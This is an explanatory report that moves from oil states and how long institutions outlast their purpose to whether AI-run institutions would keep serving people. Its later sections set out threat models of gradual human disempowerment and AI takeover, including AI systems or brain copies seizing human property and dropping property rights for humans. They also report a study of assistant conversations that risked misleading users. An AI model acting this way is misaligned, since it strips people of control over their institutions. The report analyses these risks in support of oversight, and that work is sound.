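Norwegians governed themselves long before they found oil. Their constitution dates from 1814, and the government has answered to parliament since 1884. All men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913. The first big oil field, Ekofisk, was discovered in 1969. In 1990 parliament set up a fund to invest the state's oil income abroad. Since 2001 a guideline has limited what governments should take from the fund in an average year to roughly what it is expected to earn. That limit was 4 percent of the fund until 2017 and has been 3 percent since.

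The economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik offered a general version of the Norwegian story in 2006. Where courts and officials are honest, they argued, ambitious people do best by producing something, and resource income adds to what they produce. Where institutions are weak, the same people do better by fighting over the resource income, and the country becomes poorer. They tested this on the economic growth of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990, using an index of institutional quality that runs from 0 to 1. In their results, the effect of resources on yearly growth was approximately:

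effect = resource exports as a share of national income × (−14.3 + 15.4 × institutional quality)

When resource exports make up a tenth of national income, they lower growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year if institutional quality is 0.5, and raise it by about 0.1 points if quality is 1. The effect changes from harmful to helpful at a quality of about 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached.

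The result concerns economic growth, so it doesn't directly show that good institutions protect people's political rights. The ratings of institutions also date from the 1980s, when many of the countries had already been exporting resources for decades, so resource wealth may have weakened some of the institutions.

Norway is also an imperfect test because its government never stopped taxing its people, who pay income tax and a 25 percent value-added tax on most goods, and the economy still depends on their work. Norwegian voters may have kept control of the oil money because their institutions were strong, or partly because the state still needed their taxes and work. A clean test would need a long-established democracy that stopped taxing its citizens, and there does not seem to be one.

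### Voting, organising and leaving

| Group | Still useful as | Could vote | Could organise | Could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working horses in the United States | Little, until recreation grew | No | No | No | Numbers fell by 88% |
| Citizens of democracies after the mass army | Workers and taxpayers | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Kept the vote and a growing welfare state, while taxes on the rich fell |
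| Citizens of Gulf monarchies | Officials and soldiers, hardly as taxpayers | Little or not at all | At great risk | Yes | Generous benefits, little say |
| Foreign workers in Gulf monarchies | Most of the workforce | No | At great risk | Often with difficulty | Wages but few benefits |
| Norwegians | Workers and taxpayers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept democracy and control of the oil fund |

Power predicts these outcomes better than usefulness does. The foreign workers are among the most useful people in the table, yet they receive less than the citizens they work for. But five groups is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. Horses, for instance, never had a legal right to their feed.

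The ability to leave protects people mainly when those in power need them to stay. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because it was losing workers it needed. A government funded by oil loses little when a citizen emigrates, and may be glad to see a critic go. Similarly, a strike is no threat to an employer who doesn't need the work.

As a state comes to need its taxpayers less, protest loses less of its force than other kinds of pressure, because a crowd can block a capital whether or not its members pay tax. Its force depends on how far the police and army will go to stop it. In March 2011 Bahrain, which has less oil money than its neighbours, put down protests with the help of Saudi troops.

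A vote counts the same whether or not the voter is useful, which makes it the most durable of these protections. Voters can also use it to defend their right to vote. But voting protects a benefit only if voters want to keep it. Sweden, for example, abolished its inheritance tax under the Social Democrats, the party that had done most to build the country's welfare state.

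## How long laws and agencies outlast their purpose

High taxes on the rich and votes for everyone both outlasted the world wars that helped to justify them. Institutional inertia is the tendency of laws, agencies and customs to continue after the reason for them has gone. Researchers have not measured it directly on a large scale, but they have measured how long institutions last. The results range from less than 20 years to about 200, partly because researchers define the end of an institution differently.

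### American agencies

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared lists of US federal agencies from 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 agencies on the 1923 list, 27 had disappeared by 1973, or about 15 percent in 50 years. At that rate, it would take about 200 years for half of them to disappear.

Lewis (2002) objected in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's method favours durable agencies. An agency that Congress created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones. Lewis used the government's own manual to follow 426 agencies that started between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and research institutes. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended. Lewis's article gives 62 percent,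 but Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* has the correct figure. Together the agencies had existed for about 6,550 years, so on average nearly 4 percent ended each year. If that rate were steady, half would be gone after 18 years.

This tenfold difference comes partly from sampling and partly from how Lewis defines the end of an agency. Lewis counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions changed, even if its staff and some of its work went elsewhere. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave its remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis acknowledges that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it. Lewis's figure therefore makes agencies' work look too short-lived, although Kaufman's makes the agencies themselves look too durable.

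An agency was 67 percent more likely to end in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Lewis did not measure whether an agency had finished its task or become useless, so many of the 251 agencies may have ended while people still needed them.

### National constitutions

A constitution is easier to date than an agency, because a country usually adopts and replaces it publicly. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force.

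The researchers estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than twenty years. They used a survival model, which treats the current age of a constitution still in force as its minimum lifespan. Averaging only the constitutions that had ended would have left out some of the most durable, such as that of the United States. The researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than nineteen years.

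The worldwide figure combines regions with very different averages. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, Jones (2025) found that constitutions had lasted a mean of 43 years in Western Europe and North America and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. These means include the present ages of constitutions still in force, so the final figures will be higher.

Replacing a constitution does not necessarily change how a country is governed. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844, more than any other country, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout. A constitution can also outlast the regime it was written to protect. Chile's military ruler Augusto Pinochet commissioned the 1980 constitution to entrench his regime, but it remained in force, with substantial amendments, after the country returned to democracy. Elkins and colleagues found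 that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, so some probably survive because people can give them a new purpose.

### Laws that barely passed

A law may last because people still want it, so its age alone is weak evidence of inertia. To separate the effect of passing a law from its popularity, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that won 50.1 percent of the vote was probably about as popular as one that won 49.9 percent. If proposals that narrowly passed are much more likely to be law decades later than those that narrowly failed, the vote itself must have made the difference.

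A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. Supporters of the failed policies had often got them passed later, mostly in the first few decades. Still, about half of the barely passed policies that remained in force would probably not have been law if a few more people had voted against them.

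Losing campaigners sometimes try again quickly. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examines local votes on protecting land from development. Places where a proposal narrowly failed went on to hold about one extra referendum for every two narrow defeats. An organised group that keeps caring about an issue can therefore undo some of the effect of a close result.

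| What the researchers counted | Period | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies that existed in 1923 (Kaufman) | 1923–1973 | About 200 years, if the rate held |
| US agencies that started after 1945 (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | About 18 years, if the rate held |
| National constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | Since 1789 | About 19 years |
| State policies that barely passed (Freitas-Groff) | Since 1900 | More than 100 years |

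Kaufman's figure starts from 1923, regardless of an agency's age at the time, and the others start from the year an institution or policy began. Measuring inertia requires counting from the year an institution lost its purpose, and most of these institutions had probably not lost theirs. An agency that has inspected food for a century may have lasted because people still want safe food. Biologists know roughly when the gomphotheres died out, so a fruit's survival since then is informative. Nobody seems to have assembled a large sample of institutions with equally clear dates for when they lost their purpose.

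When Freitas-Groff left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect of passing a referendum became larger, because legislatures had often removed those policies. This suggests that laws without a purpose disappear sooner than other laws. The evidence is small and depends on a judgement about which policies were obsolete, but it bears more directly on inertia than any of the lifetimes in the table.

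### Why outdated rules stay in force

People repeal an outdated rule only if they notice it and think repeal is worth the trouble. Freitas-Groff considers inattention the best explanation for his results. A referendum draws unusual attention to a policy, and interest then returns to normal. Policies that attracted more public interest before the vote, or seemed likely to attract it afterwards, persisted somewhat less. He found no sign that people had changed their minds about the policies or that the policies had built up their own support.

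Switching also takes money and effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing an old licensing system costs $100 million and then saves $10 million a year. The change pays for itself after ten years, but a government that faces an election in four years would have saved only $40 million by then. A government that abolishes an agency and regrets it must also pay to build a new one. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that US agencies were most likely to end about five years after they began, and less likely to end when the government had a large deficit. Politicians may need roughly five years to decide that an agency is not working.

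People who benefit from a rule often defend it harder than others attack it. If a subsidy costs ten million taxpayers a dollar each and gives a thousand farmers $10,000 each, each farmer has far more reason than each taxpayer to write to a representative. Politicians also defend programmes they created. Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011) quotes Paul Light, a professor of public service, as saying that plans to merge federal programmes bring out the programmes' "mothers and fathers in great distress", meaning the members of Congress behind them.

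Repeal must then pass every veto point, meaning every stage at which someone can block it. In the United States, repealing a federal law normally requires the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. If each had an even chance of approving and decided independently, repeal would succeed one time in eight. If all three always made the same decision, it would succeed half the time. Lewis's results fit this reasoning. Agencies were about twice as likely to end when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and agencies Congress had created by law were about half as likely to end as those a president could abolish alone.

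An agency's staff have usually spent years learning its work, and if that work runs out, they may look for something similar to do. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) describes this happening at the Federal Energy Administration, which the government set up in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo and expected to need for a couple of years. After the embargo ended, the agency adopted the much larger aim of making the country independent of foreign fuel. In 1977 Congress merged it into the new Department of Energy, which still exists.

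### When each step makes the next more likely

Some of these obstacles grow with time. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes processes in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. Economists call this increasing returns.

Pierson illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is twice as likely to be red as black. Once there are a thousand balls, adding another changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The final mixture could be almost anything, but the early draws largely determine it.

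Pierson applies to institutions four causes of increasing returns that the economist Brian Arthur had identified in technology. An institution may be expensive to set up, so people want to get their money's worth. They become better at working with it. It becomes more useful as others adopt it, as a shared legal standard does. People also choose what they expect others to choose. A tax rule is much harder to replace after thirty years than after one, because accountants have learned it, software companies have built it into their programs and firms have planned around it.

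The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that such traps should be rare in markets when a better option is available. An investor who sees that a different technology would pay off in the long run can put money into it and keep the profit. Pierson replies that this protection hardly exists in politics, where nobody can patent a better institution, politicians rarely plan far ahead, and the rules are often designed to make change difficult.

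Pierson's reply convincingly explains why increasing returns should be common in politics, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that people now apply the term "path dependence" to almost any process in which someone can claim increasing returns. Freitas-Groff's results also count against increasing returns as a general explanation, since the policies he studied lasted without gaining support. Increasing returns probably matter more for a pension system, which millions of people plan their lives around, than for an ordinary state regulation that most people have forgotten.

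Because of inattention and switching costs, outdated institutions don't disappear the way outdated fruit traits do. Natural selection can gradually reduce a trait that lowers fitness by 1 percent, even if no one notices the harm. A government may ignore a rule's equally small harm for a century and then repeal the whole rule in an afternoon.

### Customs in a changing environment

A custom can end without being repealed, because each generation can stop following it. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, argue that people keep customs longer where the environment has stayed similar from one generation to the next. If conditions have hardly changed, what worked for people's grandparents probably still works.

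In their model, each person chooses between two actions, only one of which suits the current environment. The right choice brings a gain b, and the wrong one an equal loss. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation. Everyone else pays a cost k to find out which action is right. In each generation there is a chance d of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. People whose method pays better have more children, so the population settles where both methods pay equally well. Solving for that point gives:

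share of traditionalists = (k − b × d) / (k × (1 − d))

If finding out the right choice uses up half the benefit of making it, 89 percent of people follow tradition when the chance of a shock is 10 percent per generation, but only 33 percent do when the chance is 40 percent.

The model also implies how long an outdated custom would last. Suppose everyone follows a custom and the environment then changes so that the other action is better. If the share of traditionalists stays at 89 percent, the share of people following the old custom falls to 89 percent in the next generation, 79 percent in the one after, and about half after six generations, or 120 years if a generation lasts 20 years. With 33 percent traditionalists, most people drop the custom within one generation. So a stable environment makes a custom more likely to be useful, but also makes it last longer once it stops being useful.

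To test the idea, Giuliano and Nunn used climate records reconstructed from sources such as tree rings and ice cores. They calculated the average temperature where people's ancestors had lived for each of seventy 20-year generations between the years 500 and 1900, then measured how much these averages varied. People whose ancestors had experienced a more variable climate said in surveys that tradition was less important to them. Customs such as cousin marriage and polygamy had changed more in countries whose people had this ancestry. Children of immigrants to the United States were less likely to speak their family's language at home if their ancestors came from places with a variable climate. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada showed a similar pattern.

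The comparison among immigrants is the most useful because it covers people who live in the same American city, so the local climate cannot explain the difference. But the survey evidence is less secure than it first appeared. In a replication that shares the original's title, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) compared the article's description of its analysis of individuals with the code and found several major inconsistencies, some of which remained after a published correction. When they made the code match the text, the link between climate and tradition became "more nuanced". The reasoning behind the model doesn't depend on these data, but the strength of the effect is uncertain.

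### Institutions without a service

The United Nations still has a Trusteeship Council, although it has had nothing to supervise since 1994. The UN Charter set it up in 1945 to oversee territories on their way to self-government, most of them former colonies of defeated countries. The last of these, Palau, became independent in October 1994, and the council suspended its work a month later. In 2005 world leaders agreed that the Charter should no longer include it. But an amendment needs approval from two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and the members have not removed the council from the Charter.

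The council has lasted more than thirty years without a function, mainly because keeping it costs almost nothing and abolishing it would take a lot of work. It has no large staff to protect, and hardly anyone benefits from it. The people it once served no longer need it and gain nothing from its survival.

An institution can also stop serving people who still need it. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as in force until the country replaces or formally suspends it, even if its rulers ignore it. Citizens may then be denied fair trials despite having a written right to them, much as the weavers of Hispaniola still inspect their eggs but miss most of the foreign ones.

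A neglected law can stay in force while people get less from it. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2024 while prices rose by more than 40 percent, so by the end it bought nearly a third less. Social Security pensions kept pace with prices over the same years because Congress had decided in the 1970s that they should rise automatically.

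## Whether institutions run by AI would go on serving people

Social Security still protects people who have stopped working, but other people's work pays for the pensions, and human officials administer them. The agencies and constitutions whose lifetimes researchers have measured all needed people in this way. Researchers can't tell from those lifetimes how long a service would last if AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, so writers on AI have had to rely mostly on argument.

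### Why institutions have served people so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to take part. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because hardly anything happens unless somebody agrees to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think that this second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

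Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it. The customer can pay for it because they earn wages too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less in wages and have less influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people could move into other jobs, but AI may eventually do those jobs as well.

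Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may apply a harsh rule leniently. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Obedient machines in these jobs would free rulers from that dependence, and better surveillance would help them stop protests early.

Kulveit and colleagues compare elements of culture to mutualists and parasites. Ideas and customs depend on people to hold them and pass them on, and some benefit those people while others exploit them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage it could do. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could keep an ideology alive among themselves.

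Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. If AI took people's jobs, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, people live well but have less and less influence. In the other, they can no longer afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Institutions would still serve people in the first outcome, but people would have little power to stop the second from following.

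People have been very much needed so far, since for over a century around 60 percent of US national output has gone to pay for labour, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

Foreign workers in the Gulf monarchies are useful but cannot safely protest, which shows that usefulness alone doesn't protect people. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing where people can withhold what others need from them, as soldiers and taxpayers sometimes can.

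### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse*, starting from countries that depend on oil revenue. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can affect whether those in charge stay in power. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of incentives to invest in people once AI can do their work.

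Drago and Laine use schools as an example. A government that expects no taxes from children's future work has less reason to pay for their schooling, even if parents always prefer a human teacher. In 2022 the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, got 11.5 percent of its government revenue from taxes on companies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In their view, a rich country whose revenue from AI companies approached those levels would be showing signs of the curse.

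They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, and its rulers know that the oil will run out, so they have some reason to develop other industries. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it would not run out.

Oil states vary more than the name "curse" suggests. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers who feared a revolt paid for hospitals and schools, while the others kept the money.

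Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. Such a government could detect most plots early and use drones against an uprising. It could also withdraw benefits once the danger had passed. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions, as in Norway, or in an economy where human work still matters.

In an interview on the podcast Limitless, Drago said that weaker incentives do not guarantee that governments will stop caring about people. Voters can still demand spending that brings in no revenue, as pensioners already do. The intelligence curse therefore seems a bigger danger in countries where people have no effective vote, and elsewhere the danger depends on whether votes continue to influence what governments do.

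### When AI does what people ask

Unlike a tree, a machine can serve people without getting anything back, because someone built it to. An AI tax office instructed to send refunds can send them to the unemployed as readily as to engineers. As long as people give the instructions, it may not matter whether anyone needs their work.

AI could even make it easier for people to control institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would keep track of complicated laws and negotiations and argue for a person's interests faster than any human could. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over work does not by itself mean losing control for good. People may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a city that lets AI run its buses keeps most of its control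 if it can still dismiss the supplier.

Whether an obedient AI institution serves the public depends on who gives it instructions. An AI army that perfectly obeys its general serves the public only if the general does. Its obedience would also remove the old safeguard of soldiers refusing orders.

Harm could also come from instructions that each look reasonable. Suppose a bank tells its AI to raise profits within the law, a ministry tells its AI to increase revenue, and a political party tells its AI to win votes. If people have little money and pay little tax, the bank and the ministry will gradually turn to richer clients. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could gradually stop serving people in this way even if every AI system follows its instructions. Companies that required human approval for each decision would lose business to faster rivals.

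People may also give control away. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, found in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk.

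This is reassuring about how often serious problems occur, but less so about whether people would object to them. Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying the words had not been theirs. The study covers private conversations, so it cannot show how a government would behave. But it does show that users' approval is a poor sign that they are in control, which matters if officials judge an AI system by how satisfied citizens are with it.

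People who rely on AI may also forget how to do the work themselves, much as animals can lose an ability that a partner supplies. Sharma and colleagues note that losing a skill does no harm in itself, as when sailors with satellite navigation no longer steer by the stars. The loss is dangerous if people need the skill to judge whether the AI is serving them or to manage without the AI.

### Laws that AIs would need among themselves

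The economist Robin Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people could do well even if they lost control to AI systems that had no particular affection for them. Someone choosing a country to retire in cares more about whether the locals will rob them than about whether the locals need their skills. If advanced robots settled disputes with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live off their property.

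Hanson compares people in that future to pensioners. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he describes a talk he gave to about 70 retirees, many of whom thought that only empathy stops younger people from killing them and taking their savings. Hanson thinks younger people also have economic reasons not to.

Guive Assadi illustrates those reasons with Alaska in *The case for AI property rights*. The state is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all. They don't, partly out of sympathy for Alaskans, but also because every other owner would then fear being next, and people would stop investing. Assadi proposes giving AIs property rights so that they would have the same reason to leave human property alone. The argument is meant to hold even if nobody needs human labour.

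That makes it more ambitious than *AI Rights for Human Safety*, in which Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They aim to make trade with people more attractive to AIs than conflict. Assadi points out that their argument assumes AIs will still want to buy human work.

This kind of protection resembles buttressing pleiotropy, in which a useless trait survives because its genes also produce a useful one. If the same courts and property rules protected both human and AI owners, an AI that weakened them to rob people would put its own property at risk. But a useless trait can disappear once a mutation separates it from the useful one, so people's protection depends on how easily someone could separate the laws that serve them from those that serve AIs.

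In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace gives two reasons for law to hold that do not depend on human kindness. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must recruit a majority before somebody reports the plan, and recruits must worry that the next majority will rob them. Both reasons weaken if an obvious line divides the victims from everyone else. The plotters can then guess which side others will take without asking, and those who join can treat the robbery as a special case that will not be repeated.

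Humans and AIs are very easy to tell apart. Assadi acknowledges that AIs could switch to a system that gives property rights only to AIs, and that his argument works only if they would lose more than they gained by switching. The argument would also fail if one AI became more powerful than everyone else combined, or if AIs could cooperate so well that they no longer needed property rules to keep the peace.

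History offers some support for both sides. Assadi notes that Britain did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But in the nineteenth century the US government took the land of the Cherokees and other peoples it had treaties with. Assadi considers this a damaging mistake, because it made other Native American nations distrust American promises. Yet white settlers seem to have kept trusting their own property rights, because they could see that the government was taking Native American land and not theirs.

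The Gulf monarchies make a similar distinction between citizens and foreign workers, and citizens do not seem to fear that the government will treat them like foreigners. The law can evidently protect one group securely while protecting another much less.

Grace therefore recommends blurring the line between people and machines. People would be safer living among many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures, if they all traded, formed friendships with one another and lived under the same law. Assadi expects something similar if AIs enter the economy gradually and work alongside people in organisations. This is plausible, but people would have to arrange it before they lose the power to do so.

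Even secure property rights protect only what people own. Hanson (2016) writes in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve in an economy that robots dominate. A majority could also raise land taxes, without breaking any property law, until people without an income had to sell their land. So shared law could let people with savings retire in comfort, but it gives AIs no reason to run a school or pay a pension.

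### Slow organisations and the people inside them

Some researchers expect institutions to change much more slowly than AI does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think people and organisations will set the pace. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, while clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They describe institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that safety-critical fields adopt new technology decades after its invention.

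Slow adoption of AI would help people because they would keep their bargaining power during the transition. Workers who are still needed can strike, and governments that still depend on their taxes have reason to listen. A few decades would be enough for voters to write protections into law. Such laws might last a long time, since many policies that barely passed in American referendums were still in force a century later.

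But Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that institutions would go on serving people nobody needed. Slow adoption delays when AI replaces people. Inertia would have to keep institutions serving those people after AI had replaced them, and replacing them could weaken that inertia.

Outdated rules survive for several reasons, and AI would probably affect each differently. The right-hand column below is inference, since none of these writers has gone through the reasons one by one.

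| What keeps an outdated rule in force | What might happen once AI replaces officials |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices the rule | Weaker, because AI could review a whole legal code cheaply |
| Switching to a new system takes money and effort | Weaker, because AI could rewrite software and procedures |
| Staff defend their own work | Gone, unless someone builds AI systems to do the same |
| People who benefit defend the rule | Unchanged while they can still vote and organise |
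| Several bodies must agree to repeal it | Unchanged while people hold the seats and others obey the result |

The last two reasons matter most to people, and both depend on somebody enforcing the law. At present, soldiers and officials do that, partly by refusing unlawful orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlawful order needs 100 people to carry it out and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 99 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, that chance falls to 23 percent. A single refusal would not always stop the order, and soldiers influence one another, but the example shows how a constitution could protect people much less even if its text stayed the same.

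AI officials could also refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more consistently than people, who may fear for their jobs or families. Whether they did would depend on who designed them and who could alter them later, so a design decision would replace millions of separate people as the source of inertia.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, does not promise a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, some officials will remain, but their number and powers will matter. A few supervisors approving thousands of AI decisions a day would offer little of the old resistance.

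Hanson has a different reason to doubt that inertia would carry over. He thinks shared languages, laws and governments are among the longest-lasting things people make, because it is hard for everyone to switch at once. But if robots unlike people took over directly, they might replace these whole arrangements with ones that suited them better. Hanson wrote this before language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Such systems fit into offices more easily than the robots he had in mind, because they can work with the letters, forms and laws people use. This makes a gradual takeover of existing institutions more likely, at least at first.

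### How long the service might last

Selection can act on institutions as it does on trees if those that spend less on people grow faster. Suppose institutions that serve people control 99 percent of all resources and rivals that do not serve people control the other 1 percent. The formula for the decline of thick-pulped trees then applies, except that growth here compounds continuously over years:

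odds = 99 × e^(−g × t)

The odds are the resources of the institutions that serve people divided by those of their rivals, g is the gap between the two yearly growth rates, and t is the number of years. The institutions that serve people fall to half of all resources in about 230 years if they grow 2 percentage points a year more slowly than their rivals, and in about 23 years if they grow 20 points more slowly.

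| Gap in yearly growth | Years until the share is half | Years until it is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 920 | 1,840 |
| 2 points | 230 | 460 |
| 5 points | 92 | 184 |
| 20 points | 23 | 46 |

These figures illustrate which factors matter and are not a forecast. Nobody has measured the gap in growth rates, and it need not stay constant. Today it may favour institutions that serve people, since healthy and educated workers help an economy grow. The rivals' starting share matters less than the gap. If they began with 10 percent instead of 1, the time to reach half would drop from 230 years to 110, whereas a gap one-tenth as large would make it ten times as long.

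A falling share does not have to make people poorer. If institutions that serve people grow by 3 percent a year and their rivals by 23 percent, the first group will have about twice its original resources by the time its share is down to half. But some resources, such as land, hardly grow, so people with twice as much money could still be outbid for farmland.

Ownership could slow the decline. Hanson expects people to live on investments in the robot economy, which would grow along with it. If human and AI owners earned the same return, but people spent 3 percent of their wealth each year while AIs reinvested everything, people's share would take about 150 years to fall to half. But English landowners lost power to industrial entrepreneurs even though no one seized their land, an example Kulveit and colleagues take from an essay by Beren Millidge. The landowners' wealth was tied up in an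 industry that grew more slowly than the new ones.

Competition also affects the gap. A government with no serious rivals can support people indefinitely, even if this slows growth somewhat. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that a country which taxed AI to give everyone an income might fall behind countries that did not. However, the burden could shrink as the economy grew. If supporting everyone took 20 percent of output and output then rose tenfold, the same support would take 2 percent, and a rival would gain much less by refusing to pay it.

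AI systems replace one another quickly, which is a separate risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in the spring of 2025, and by the start of January 2026 Assadi was writing about Claude 4.5 Opus. Suppose each replacement has a 1 percent chance of ending a service, perhaps because the new system interprets its instructions differently. A service run by officials who each work for about 30 years would go through roughly three replacements in a century and have a 97 percent chance of surviving. If a new AI system took over every year, the chance would be 37 percent.

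Bryan Caplan made a similar calculation in a debate about *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about a world run by computer copies of human brains. These copies would typically think about a thousand times faster than people. Caplan, an economist, argued on Econlib that even if each generation of copies had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40 percent per human year. His estimate implies about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, with 25-year generations, there would be about 40, and the risk would be 18 percent in the first year and 63 percent over five. Hanson replied that he had offered people "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees.

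Both calculations assume that every replacement carries the same risk. Developers can test a new system before switching off the old one, which could bring the risk per replacement well below 1 percent. Hanson suggests in Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2* that older generations could pay younger ones by contract to keep particular loyalties. AI systems that expected to become obsolete might also want protection for owners who no longer worked, which AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses under the heading of AI retirement. Hanson similarly expects retired brain copies to be allies of retired people.

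*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates that people's ability to govern would decline beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years of such systems taking hold, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These figures are too speculative to use for planning, because they come from a simulation whose equations the author chose and no data on real institutions support them.

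People could lengthen all these periods by intervening. Kulveit and colleagues think this is still possible and propose tracking how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of the most important ones, and taxing AI revenue to support people. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. International agreements would reduce that incentive. People are in the best position to demand such rules while others still need their work, so a measure that adds only ten years may be worth a lot if they use the time to secure more lasting ones.

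### Where the comparison with biology fails

Kulveit and colleagues compare harmful ideas to parasites, but none of the writers on AI cited here compares institutions to trees that have lost the animals that spread their seeds. That comparison is this report's inference, as are the calculation of resource shares and the likeness between shared law and buttressing pleiotropy. All three are only as good as the match between plants and institutions, which is poor in several ways.

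Unlike the gomphotheres, people would still be present, which helps them because they can vote, sue, strike and buy things. But serving them would go on using resources, which puts the service at greater risk than a squirrel's unused defence against snakes. A hospital for people whose work nobody needs would use electricity and land every day, and anyone who wanted these for something else could see how much. The pansies near Paris are a closer match than the giant fruits, because some bees were still visiting the flowers while the nectar declined.

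People also design institutions, whereas natural selection has no foresight. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about culture, which people can guide through schools and public debate. A legislature could require every AI company to support people as a condition of doing business, whereas a tree cannot stop its neighbours from making less pulp. In the calculation above, this rule would remove the 1 percent of rivals before they could grow.

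Finally, a mutation takes many generations to spread through a forest, but a company could update the software of every AI clerk in a country overnight. The growth formula therefore suits a world with many independent institutions and works badly if a few companies supply all of them. In that case, a service might stay intact for decades and then stop everywhere on the same day.

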